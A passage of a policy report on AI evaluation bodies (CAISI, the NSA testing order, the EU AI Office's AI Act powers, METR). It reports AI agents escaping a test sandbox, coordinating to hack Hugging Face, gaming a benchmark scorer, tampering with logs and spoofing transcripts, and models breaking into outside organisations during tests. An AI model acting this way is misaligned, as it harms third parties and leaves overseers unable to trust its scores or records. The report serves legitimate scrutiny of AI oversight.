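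The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the system, but the NSA's director does not have to consult either of them before deciding whether a model qualifies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. But Transformer cites reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards for models.

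The NSA helps set the threshold under this system, and its director also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. There is no public definition of a covered model, so a developer or a member of Congress cannot check whether the NSA has applied its own standard consistently.

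The NSA has a case for secrecy. It knows a lot about hacking, and publishing its tests would let developers train on them and might show foreign governments what it considers dangerous. NIST's face recognition tests are also partly secret, but outsiders can spot published results that make no sense, and NIST never decides whether a product exceeds an official threshold. The NSA's results may go to AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require the NSA to publish anything.

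The system also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The agencies finished the voluntary part by the deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government does not appear to have published it, so outsiders can't tell which developers have joined, how long they let the government test their models, or whether the NSA has yet designated any of them.

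### What the halt to publication covered

About a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked companies to withhold models from AISI.

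In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST lists several publications since the instruction, so the Associated Press's statement in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
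| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Chinese model, with AISI |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese open-weight model |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents with AI agents | Guidance for developers and testers |
| 24 November | Draft practices for evaluating uplift | Guidance for testers |

Four of these came out before the Associated Press story. They are also substantial. The full report behind the July summary, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long. It is dated 8 July, so CAISI finished it about a month after the reported instruction, and published it nine days later.

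*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting the agent down, and strengthening containment before restarting it. Under the guidance, a company should also notify the government and share information with the public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST is taking comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

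The three assessments use American models for comparison, but none is mainly about one. The instruction may therefore have applied only to reports on American models, or it may have covered every model at first and officials may have relaxed it by mid-July. The later assessments do not show which happened, because CAISI was already publishing little about American models. The last full report on an American model in NIST's list covers OpenAI's o1 and dates from December 2024, though CAISI had run dozens of unpublished evaluations since then.

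The public can learn from CAISI how well a Chinese model hacks, but not how well the latest OpenAI model does. AISI also keeps much of its work private, but it has published unflattering results about American models, including GPT-6 Astra. A US agency risks little politically by criticising a foreign competitor, so CAISI's work on Chinese models would be more persuasive if it published equally detailed reports on American ones, including unflattering results.

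### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

CAISI was well placed to advise on the June export controls that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. It could test whether users were able to get around the models' guardrails, and it had an agreement with Anthropic. Its staff seem to have tested a model in the days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

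Other people made the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls. Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took up Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system. She and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

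Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos. The list included Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and several presidential aides, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources and differ on some points. Axios describes Lutnick as central, while Transformer describes him as less important than Bessent, Wiles and Sacks. Neither reports what CAISI's tests found or whether the results supported Amazon's concerns. The results could have shaped the decision to lift the controls at the end of June without anyone telling a reporter. Transformer's conclusion that they had little influence is plausible, but it rests mostly on CAISI's absence from other people's accounts.

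Much less is public about GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, and that CAISI was only peripherally involved. The June order gave the government no power to hold a model back. But Axios wrote that the controls on Anthropic had in effect created a licensing system that could extend to other developers. That possibility may explain why OpenAI accepted the delay.

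The companies' documents also suggest that CAISI had a small part in testing these models. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, but none that CAISI had. Perhaps CAISI reported its findings privately, or the June instruction kept them out of the cards. But OpenAI publicly credited CAISI's staff in 2025 for finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so companies are at least sometimes willing to name it.

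Political appointees normally make decisions like these. A technical agency can tell them whether a safeguard works, but someone else has to weigh the danger against the effects on business and relations with allies. Hurricane forecasters in the United States also leave evacuation orders to other officials, but those officials have an official forecast in front of them and would have to explain why they ignored it. By contrast, no law requires the government or the companies to act on CAISI's results, or even to read them, and because the results on American models were secret, outsiders could not ask why a decision departed from them.

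CAISI was willing to contradict DeepSeek's account of its own model, so it clearly does not just pass along developers' claims. Its problem in June was closer to irrelevance. A larger budget would have let it run more tests but would not have given it a place in the meetings where officials decided what to do about Mythos.

### Closer to the White House

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The story does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI but said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks.

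Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy in the public's interest. The White House had already removed one CAISI director and told the center to pause its reports, so being part of the Commerce Department had given CAISI little protection. An informal arrangement could weaken that protection further, because Congress would have more trouble finding out who had asked for a change to a report.

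Others think the arrangement could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is quite strong, because White House officials and cabinet members made the June decisions, and CAISI might have had more effect if its director had reported to one of them. In September, Trump asked AI companies for a voluntary safety pact and "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves. CAISI could also be useful there, since it already has agreements with five of the main developers and staff who know how to test their models.

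The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets CAISI's regular budget. Some members want to increase that budget and write CAISI's duties into law, and by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. White House backing could help such a bill pass, but an informal reporting line does not bring in money by itself.

CAISI could gain influence and lose independence at the same time. Officials who use its results to make decisions have good reason to want them accurate, but much less reason to publish them.

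## The EU AI Office and the legal power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to order a company to open a frontier model to government testers, and to fine companies that refuse. Neither AISI nor CAISI can do this. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work. By early December the Office had sent dozens of requests for information, but there was no public sign that it had used its powers to test a model.

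### What the law requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

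Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

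So the law leaves the routine testing to developers, and gives the Commission powers to check it.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, with its own staff or appointed experts, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

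ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists giving misleading information and failing to provide access to a model among the grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### How a compulsory test would work

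The Commission set out the procedure in July 2026. Together with the text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 92*, it implies roughly these steps:

1. The AI Office requests documents. It can test a model to check compliance only if the documents are insufficient, but it can also test one to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists.
2. The Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also talk to the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.
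3. The Commission issues a decision that states what access it needs, why, and by when.
4. Its staff or outside experts run the tests.
5. If they find a serious problem, the Commission can order changes or take the model off the market.
6. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply.

The European Commission could get much deeper access than AISI is known to have had. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the source code, the model's parameters, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. For example, the Commission could order OpenAI to show it the full reasoning of GPT-5, which AISI could not read when it tested the model for sabotage.

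The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. This would help keep the test questions secret, although officials would have to trust the company to comply or find a way to check. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the access, so that a developer could not obstruct a long test by serving the model slowly.

The main weakness is that a compulsory test will probably begin after a model's launch, whereas AISI often starts testing before it. The Act does not require developers to submit each new model to the Office for testing before release, and it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. In an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the law, which would be hard to get for a model that no official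 had seen.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged, so the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

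The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can impose daily penalties on a company that resists, and recover the cost of investigating one that broke the rules.

These powers do not cover the underlying model. An official investigating a chatbot could search the developer's European offices, but the Office would have to use Article 92 to test the chatbot's model. A search might also find little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of their research outside the EU.

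### The first four months

The Office began with requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August and adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

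The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Office had left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them in recent months.

Two incidents in the summer were the first hard cases. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his reminder that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

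By mid-October the Office had asked both companies for more information. It had read the documents they volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, monitoring and external evaluation.

By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg story that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine, recall or compulsory test.

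The investigations may fail because of the exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and lawyers disagreed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could argue that the developers had failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the Office will have no power over some of the most dangerous events inside a laboratory, because they happen before a product exists.

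### Staff, pay and outside help

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. That is about one person for each company that received a request in August, and roughly a third the size of AISI's technical staff.

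The Office is growing and has advertised 40 new contract positions in two of its units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. But EU law fixes contract staff's pay scale, and even its top grade is well below AISI's £145,000 limit, although EU salaries are exempt from national income tax. Contract staff in Commission departments also generally can't stay for more than six years, so an office that hires testers this way will keep losing people who have learned the job. The Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

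Outside scientists provide some of the missing expertise. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms advises the Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing models. Panel members can alert the Office to a risk, and the Commission can appoint them directly to carry out a test. But these advisers have other jobs, so they cannot replace a permanent team that builds and maintains cyber ranges.

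The Commission has turned to contractors for much of the specialised work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, roughly what AISI spends in six weeks. The tender had separate lots for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, manipulation, and wider social risks, plus one for software to test AI agents. The Office's staff can probably run public benchmarks and some hacking tests themselves, though the tender suggests they wanted help even with hacking, their strongest subject. They are much more likely to have to buy tests of biological weapons knowledge, which need laboratory scientists.

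The Office does not need its own chips to run a closed model, because the Commission can require the developer to provide fast enough access for a test. It would need them to test open-weight models at scale, and it does not seem to have published how much computing power it has.

Buying tests can create conflicts of interest, because few organisations can test a frontier model and many of those have worked for the companies that build them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers or staff they share. The developer can also object to the choice. The rules do not automatically disqualify experts with such ties, which is sensible because a strict ban might leave nobody to hire.

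### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The Omnibus notes that following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied, but the Office will use the Code as a guide when it checks a signatory.

The Code's safety chapter asks for more outside testing than the Act does. In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. A signatory can skip this only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if the signatory searched early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

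The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests, whereas AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, their written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

These are good terms, but the developer chooses the evaluator. The developer also writes the Model Report, which describes the tests and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office around the time of release, so for a typical launch the Office gets its first detailed information about a model from the company that wants to sell it. The public may see only a summary.

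OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the general-purpose AI code of practice in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

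### Access and expertise

Supporters of compulsory access can point to September 2026, when a request from the White House was enough to interrupt AISI's early testing. A developer that refused a formal demand from the Commission would risk a large fine or the loss of the European market. Before August the EU, like AISI, had to rely on developers' goodwill. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April, but by June the company had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access and had not yet provided it.

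The legal power is an advantage, but its coverage differs from that of AISI's agreements. It is strongest for models already on sale in Europe and weakest for unreleased ones, the kind AISI lost access to in September. Neither it nor a British law would settle a direct conflict with Washington, although a developer would lose more by leaving the EU market than by leaving Britain's.

The opposite worry is that an office with too few testers will spend its time reading what companies send it. The AI Office's record up to December fits this, since every known step was a request for information or a review of the answers. The Federal Aviation Administration's legal power over the 737 MAX did not make up for its dependence on Boeing for information.

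Still, the Office does more than pass on a system card when it reads documents under the AI Act. A company decides what goes in its system card, but the Office chooses its own questions and can fine a company for a misleading answer. It can also compare the replies of 30 companies, and internal records may contradict what a developer has told the public. The Office rejected the first documents that OpenAI and Anthropic offered. But records contain only what the developer's staff noticed and wrote down. If they never tried the right attack, or gave a model too few tokens to finish a long task, the Office would need its own testers to find what they missed.

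Four months is also a short time to judge a regulator. The Act requires the Office to request documents before it tests a model for compliance, which partly explains the slow start. However, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in those four months, and AISI tested both before release.

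## METR, a private evaluator with access inside the laboratories

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has no legal powers and gets access to a company only when the company agrees. By late August 2026, when the EU AI Office sent its first requests for information, three METR researchers had spent six days inside OpenAI studying the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and another METR team had begun an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic.

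### Money, staff and the time horizon

METR, pronounced "meter", is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. Its website lists 27 technical staff, about a quarter as many as AISI has. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times CAISI's regular annual allocation, although METR's donors may be spreading their money over several years.

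METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of companies that build frontier models. It does accept free tokens from these companies, in amounts it calls significant. The tokens are valuable because long tests use many of them. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could still pay its staff, but it would have to buy tokens or run shorter tests.

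Public institutes also fund METR. AISI is one of its donors, and the EU AI Office has a small contract with it for advice on assessing whether people could lose control of AI.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which AISI also uses in its hacking tests. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people need for each task. Its headline figure is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of the tasks that take a person two hours and 20 percent of those that take 32 hours. METR's headline figure would be about eight hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. AISI's figure, which requires 80 percent success, would be two hours.

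To find that midpoint, a tester needs tasks that the model often fails. As models improve, those tasks take people longer, and it costs more to write them and to time people doing them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This is probably one reason METR now puts more effort into examining what happens inside the companies.

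### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. The same month, METR called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

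Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised the main findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that their main motive seems to have been to find out how the scoring program worked.

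This explanation differs from OpenAI's first one, and the difference matters for preventing a repeat. A company that thought its agents were seeking the answers might store the answers somewhere safer, which would do little to stop agents that were trying to understand the scorer. The investigators also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so anyone who relied on the agents' own records could have been misled.

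OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by defining the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the team kept mostly to that week. According to the report's opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, the team did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, or its plans for repairs. The three people on the team also had only six days to study 1,200 agents. METR could explain fairly well why the attack happened, but it could not say whether OpenAI had handled it properly.

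The prospect of an outside review can also make a company recheck its own records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

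### Reviewing Anthropic's argument about misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It divides this argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

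METR reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the work "relatively lightweight". The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had left out of the public one, but they had no other evidence from the company. They could not test whether the evidence behind the argument was sound.

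Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mostly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

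The reason for the low risk matters more than the verdict. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. A public body that read only Anthropic's conclusion would have missed this. METR reached its view from a single document, so careful readers at AISI or CAISI could have done the same if Anthropic had given them the internal version.

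### Measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's November assessment went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

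The main public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
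| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

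METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The tasks also have clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier research.

Access changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, an analyst could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

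METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

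Anthropic's public statement was therefore technically defensible but misleading, and only someone with the private version could have shown this. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

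### Redactions and the terms of entry

METR's access and publication rights vary because it negotiates them separately for each project. The table includes an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risk that AI agents would act against the companies using them.

| Work | Access | Company's rights over the text | What the company held back |
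|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | Tests of internal models, including their written reasoning, and private evidence | Approve which private evidence METR disclosed | Nothing important, except where the report notes it |
| Hugging Face investigation (OpenAI) | Six days on site | Redact | Nothing important, except where the report notes it |
| Misalignment review (Anthropic) | Internal version of one report | Redact, or veto publication | Nothing |
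| Acceleration assessment (Anthropic) | Eleven weeks, internal data and interviews | Redact private information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed the most material from the project with the deepest access to its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

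This is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR. They cannot check its conclusions the way outsiders can recalculate the errors in a hurricane forecast. The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine them, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

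Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair. Details of how a leading laboratory trains its models would help its competitors, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026).

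A veto is a more serious limit than a redaction, because the public may never learn that a review existed. Anthropic had a veto in October but did not use it, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication checks. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, after Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid conflict with the laboratory, whatever its rules on money. METR's published criticism suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far.

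METR has no legal right to return to either company, even to check whether OpenAI made its repairs or whether Anthropic's research has sped up again. Major banks, by contrast, have "resident examiners", teams of regulators who work inside their offices and whom the banks cannot send away over findings they dislike. In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggested that AI regulators might learn from this arrangement.

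### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

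OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly say which information or policies it meant.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he was not supposed to. Outsiders cannot judge without the messages or the policy. OpenAI did not cut all ties with METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses.

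The dismissals could still make METR's work harder. An outsider can rarely tell from documents what they leave out, so an evaluator depends on employees to point out the gaps. The three researchers feared that the dismissals, and how OpenAI communicated about them, had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. An OpenAI employee who is unsure how much it is safe to tell METR may say nothing, as the Boeing employees did about the 737 MAX simulator test.

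A law could protect employees who answer a public institute's questions. METR can promise to keep a source's name secret, but it cannot stop a company from firing that person.

### What governments could see

No government body is known to have had comparable access to the Hugging Face records or Anthropic's research data. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general expressed interest. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no US agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

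Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee oversees disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in September about the company's handling of the breach. The EU AI Office also asked for documents. Both could challenge OpenAI's answers, but METR's researchers had already worked with the company's records on its premises. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate, so a private body was explaining to legislators an incident that their own agencies had not been able to examine.

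AISI did have first-hand evidence of a similar event, because Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during AISI's own hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did at the time. It published its findings on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment. A public institute that runs its own tests can therefore investigate some incidents without an invitation, but it needs one to investigate incidents inside a laboratory.

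METR also had access to at least one model that AISI probably did not. On 22 September, the day Claude Opus 5.5 launched, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of the model. METR is a private American organisation, and the White House's reported request to withhold new models applied only to the British institute.

### Whether METR helps or displaces public institutes

METR's supporters can argue that it fills a gap governments have left. It corrected OpenAI's first explanation of an attack and showed that Anthropic's public report had understated what the private one contained. Without METR, the public would probably not have learned either fact in 2026. METR can also pass on its skills, as it does through its contract with the EU AI Office. Some reformers want governments to license private verifiers to do this kind of work routinely.

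The opposite worry is that METR's visits make public evaluation capacity seem less urgent. A company can point to an independent investigation even if it chose the dates, topics and length of the visit. Ministers can cite METR's conclusions without paying for a public team that could reach its own. METR has said in the past that it does not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight, so treating its reports as either would go beyond what it offers.

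METR's work has shown little sign so far of reducing political pressure. Hawley's inquiry came two weeks after the Hugging Face report, and the experts quoted by Common Dreams used the incident to argue for a federal investigator that could compel documents and testimony, with METR as a possible partner. But interest in Congress does not amount to a working agency. METR has also attracted far more money than CAISI.

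An institute that simply repeated METR's November findings would be relaying METR's judgment of Anthropic's claims without being able to check it, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version. Anthropic could solve much of this by giving AISI or CAISI the full version. It said it was concerned that the information would help rival developers. Neither institute builds frontier models, although either could leak the information. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could obtain the documents without the company's agreement, but Congress would then need experts to interpret them.

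METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, a little over half a year's work for one person. AISI could spare that much, and probably even CAISI could, so a lack of staff does not explain why no public institute did the same study. An institute would have needed Anthropic's consent or a law giving it access.

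## Competing proposals for what public institutes should produce

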